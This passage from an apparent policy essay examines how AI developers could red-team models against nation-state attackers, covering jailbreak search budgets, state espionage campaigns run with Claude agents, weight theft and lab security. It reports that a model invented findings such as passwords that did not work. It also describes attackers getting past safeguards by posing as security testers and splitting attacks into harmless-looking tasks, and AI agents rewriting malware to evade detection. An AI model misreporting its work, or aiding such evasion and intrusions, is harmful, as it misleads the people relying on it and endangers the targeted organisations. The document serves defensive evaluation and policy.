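The same help from a model can also do more harm when a state receives it, because of what the state already owns. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. The agency also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A state that stole such a discovery could use it on messages it has already stored, while a criminal would first have to intercept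 some. A capability test that records only whether the model can break a cipher would miss this difference.

### A thousand times the budget

One reply is that extra spending has diminishing returns. Under the logarithmic trend in UK AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. The $1 billion limit for an OC5 operation is a thousand times the $1 million limit for OC3, but that is only about ten doublings.

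Ten doublings of the budget are a small advantage only if each one adds few percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of tasks at the red team's budget.

| Gain per doubling | Success with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 23% |
| 2 points | 40% |
| 4 points | 60% |
| 5.4 points | 74% |

The lowest slope is about what UK AISI's researchers count as weak growth, and the highest comes from UK AISI's hypothetical example of cost per success. The advantage is therefore small only if the curve had almost flattened when the red team stopped. The trend may well flatten later, though the agents in *When Agents Slow Down* were still improving after a thousandfold increase. The average also doesn't show which tasks become possible only at the larger budget, and the state's target may be one of them.

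The larger problem is that the argument concerns tokens, a resource in which states have little advantage. A run of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10, so a thousand times as many would cost about $10,000, which even an OC2 attacker working alone can afford. States have a greater advantage in insiders, intercepted communications and unpublished methods, and the token curve doesn't measure the effect of any of these.

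A state's larger budget could also help it find jailbreaks that a red team missed. If a red team has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each extra dollar spent searching adds the same chance of success as the last, an attacker with ten times the budget has a 40% chance and one with a hundred times the budget has a 99.4% chance. Real searches slow down as the good ideas run out. But even if the share of requests that no attempt has jailbroken falls only as a power law with an exponent of 0.4, a thousand times as many attempts would cut it from 30% to about 2%. Account bans limit this advantage, though less for a state that can create false identities in bulk.

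### What states have done with AI so far

Much of the public evidence on state hackers' use of AI is in two reports by one developer, Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) describes a separate attack on Taiwan.

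| Case | Who was behind it | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign of September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Espionage centred on Ukraine | An actor whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
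| Group in Changsha, China | Chinese-speaking operators; Anthropic names no state | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen data; new flaws in a major security product |
| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Experts suspect Chinese hackers; unconfirmed | 21 government systems mapped in four days | 85 accounts cracked; 2,500 personnel records taken |

In the 2025 campaign, the operators ran groups of agents on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical stretch of work described in its report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the model's longer runs were also the ones that took more of a person's time, the model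 did 18 to 30 hours of work for each hour a person spent. A red team that stands in for such a group therefore needs agents as well as people, or it will get much less done per hour of human work than the attackers do.

The group didn't need a state's resources to get past the safeguards. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Most of their tools were open-source. A modest red team could have found the same weakness, so Anthropic didn't need a bigger budget to find it. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported.

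By 2026, attackers had automated more of the work. In the Russian case, Anthropic found that the actor used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the actor's malware, AI agents revised it until it was no longer detected. The actor also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

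The Changsha group is harder to place on a scale of attackers. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Yet one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month, and another gathered open-source material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. The operators manually hacked only victims in China, but their automated tools also targeted foreign governments.

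Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Its report also describes a lone French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations, using stolen keys that billed other customers for the model. One person with agents and somebody else's account can now do work that used to take a team. A developer that prepares only for small, poorly funded attackers may therefore already need to test against methods it had associated with states.

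Accounts of the Taiwan attack disagree on how automated it was. Some experts called it the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, but Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) also reports the ministry's statement that the agencies successfully "handled" the incident, although the 2,500 records suggest that they didn't handle all of it in time.

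These cases give only a minimum for how much states use AI. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work, that states prefer models nobody monitors, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

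### Whether a state needs the model

A state with its own hackers and weapons scientists may have little use for a chatbot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts this for models that don't greatly exceed human ability, since a capable state might find it easier to do the work itself than to get a model to do it. But the paper makes an exception for models that save a lot of money or allow automation on a new scale, even if they are worse than human experts.

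The hacking cases fit the exception. The Russian actor probably had skilled people already, and none of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. The attackers used AI because it let them work faster and against more targets at once. A capability test that checks only whether the model can do something experts can't would have missed this benefit.

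A better test for states would measure how much more a team can do with the model. A developcould hire two equally experienced teams of ten hackers, give one of them a helpful-only model, and count how many practice networks each breaks into in a month. If the team with the model gets into twelve and the other into four, the model has tripled what a state could do with the same staff. Hiring teams of this size for a month is also within a realistic budget for a developer, and the comparison doesn't require knowing a state's most secret methods. However, the test would miss any advantage that comes from combining those methods with the model.

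A state could also use a model developed in its own country or download an open-weight one. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic puts the open-weight GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos for hacking. If a state has an equally good model on its own computers, red teaming Claude's filters won't affect what it can do.

However, the alternatives may also depend on leading models. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. To the extent that distillation works, the safeguards that detect and block it also affect how good a state's alternatives are. A red team that tests only for harmful answers won't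 test those safeguards, because each question used for distillation may be harmless.

Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that China's minister of state security named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. The minister didn't accuse anyone of using them against China, and a security chief has reasons to stress a foreign threat. Still, the warning suggests that at least one powerful state thinks these models add something to the threats it faces.

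The risk of detection may keep a state from using a foreign company's service for its most secret operations, but it doesn't keep states away altogether. Anthropic could see what the Changsha group asked for, and identified its probable city and two members' field of study. In the Russian case it learned an operator's online alias and which organisations were on the target list. An intelligence service would rather not reveal all this to an American company, but the Russian actor and the 2025 Chinese group used Claude anyway, presumably because the help was worth the risk or because they could tolerate losing the accounts.

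A red team has better access than a state using an ordinary account, which partly makes up for the red team's smaller budget. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to their models, filters and training data. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the same material from attackers, and states are the attackers most likely to obtain it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore calls protecting the weights critical for any safety argument that relies on evaluators' special access.

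### Public accounts and stolen weights

The two main ways for a state to get dangerous help from a closed model call for different red teams.

| Route | What stops the state | Which test budget matters |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through public accounts | Refusals, filters, identity checks and bans | The safeguard test, with enough accounts and attempts to represent a state |
| Theft of the weights | The company's security | A security test that attacks its networks, staff and buildings |
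| Use of the stolen model | The state's own skill and computers | The capability test, including fine-tuning |

Once someone steals a model's weights, the safeguards around the public service no longer matter. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

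Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state has a 10% chance of getting what it wants through public accounts and, independently, a 40% chance of stealing the weights. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 46%. Halving the chance of misuse through accounts lowers that total only to 43%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 28%. Any developer that thinks theft is the likelier route should therefore spend its next dollar on security testing, even if its jailbreak tests are small.

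Stolen weights lose value as open-weight models catch up, which UK AISI has estimated takes four to seven months for hacking. If that is right, a thief's lead lasts only that long, plus any time left before the stolen model's release. But a few months could be enough for a state to find flaws in important software before defenders do.

An attacker may also get in through a supplier. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic was investigating how a group of users gained "unauthorised access" to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. They could use the restricted model without having its weights. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal did get one vendor's keys to several AI services. A security test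 limited to the developer's own network would miss this route, which a state could pursue more patiently.

### How well the laboratories resist theft

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal's account, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. A company below that level might not reliably stop a well-funded criminal group either.

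Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can miss defences, but they can also miss weaknesses. Reuters couldn't verify the report. The best support for it is Anthropic's own risk report from August, which, according to Faisal, said that the company's security for its more capable models wasn't good enough. The risk report put state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws outside the scope of Anthropic's current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

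A billion-dollar red team would very likely break into Anthropic's systems, but the company would learn little from this, because it has already said that it can't rule out a break-in by a determined state. A cheaper test with leg-ups would be more useful at this stage, since it could show which inner defence fails first. The budget will matter much more when a company claims to have reached level 4 or 5, because anyone relying on that claim would need to know whether the testers had anything like a state's tools and time.

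The admission also affects capability tests, because if a state can steal a model's weights, the model is in effect open-weight for that state. The developer should test it as thoroughly as a model it planned to release openly, with a fine-tuning budget like the seven-figure one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A developer that tests its closed models less thoroughly, on the grounds that nobody outside can alter them, is relying on security that its own reports may not support.

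AI companies are trying to close the gap with state attackers by hiring former intelligence officers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Constantin also quotes the head of the security firm Strider, who says that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. These hires can tell a red team how a state would recruit an insider or how long it would wait, but they can't bring their former agency's tools. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that governments should require them to.

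### Testing by governments in secret

An intelligence agency could supply much of what a company's red team lacks. It knows more than any company about what foreign states can do, and it may have similar tools. Those tools would already be paid for, so the agency would have the same low marginal cost as the attackers. In the earlier example, it could run a test for $50,000 that would cost a private red team $5.05 million.

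*AI Security Priorities* supports such cooperation. It argues that no single company can handle state threats, and recommends that governments share classified intelligence about attackers with AI developers. Experts consulted for the paper ranked better information sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Sharing is also simpler than testing. If an agency told a developer which class of tool to assume, the company's own team could run the test with leg-ups.

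A secret test also has weaknesses. The agency may hold back its best method to avoid revealing it to the company's staff, and so produce a result that is too reassuring. It may also discover a flaw that it would rather exploit than report, particularly in software that foreign governments use too. And it knows its own country's abilities much better than those of its rivals, whose secret methods it still has to estimate.

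Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The dispute over the US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 became easier to judge only after an outside expert had read the jailbreak report and Anthropic had published its own tests. Neither could have happened if the evidence had been classified. A classified test that found no problems would be just as hard to check, and a developer could cite it in a safety report without anyone learning whether the agency had spent two days or six months on it.

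Agencies could publish the budget and outcome of a test without revealing the methods, much as the public learned how often mock attackers beat the guards at US nuclear plants in the 1990s. For an AI company, a useful public summary would state the class of attacker simulated, the hours and compute spent, any access or other help the team was given, and whether the team reached the weights. A second body with security clearance but no hacking operations of its own could check these figures and confirm that the agency had reported every flaw it found.
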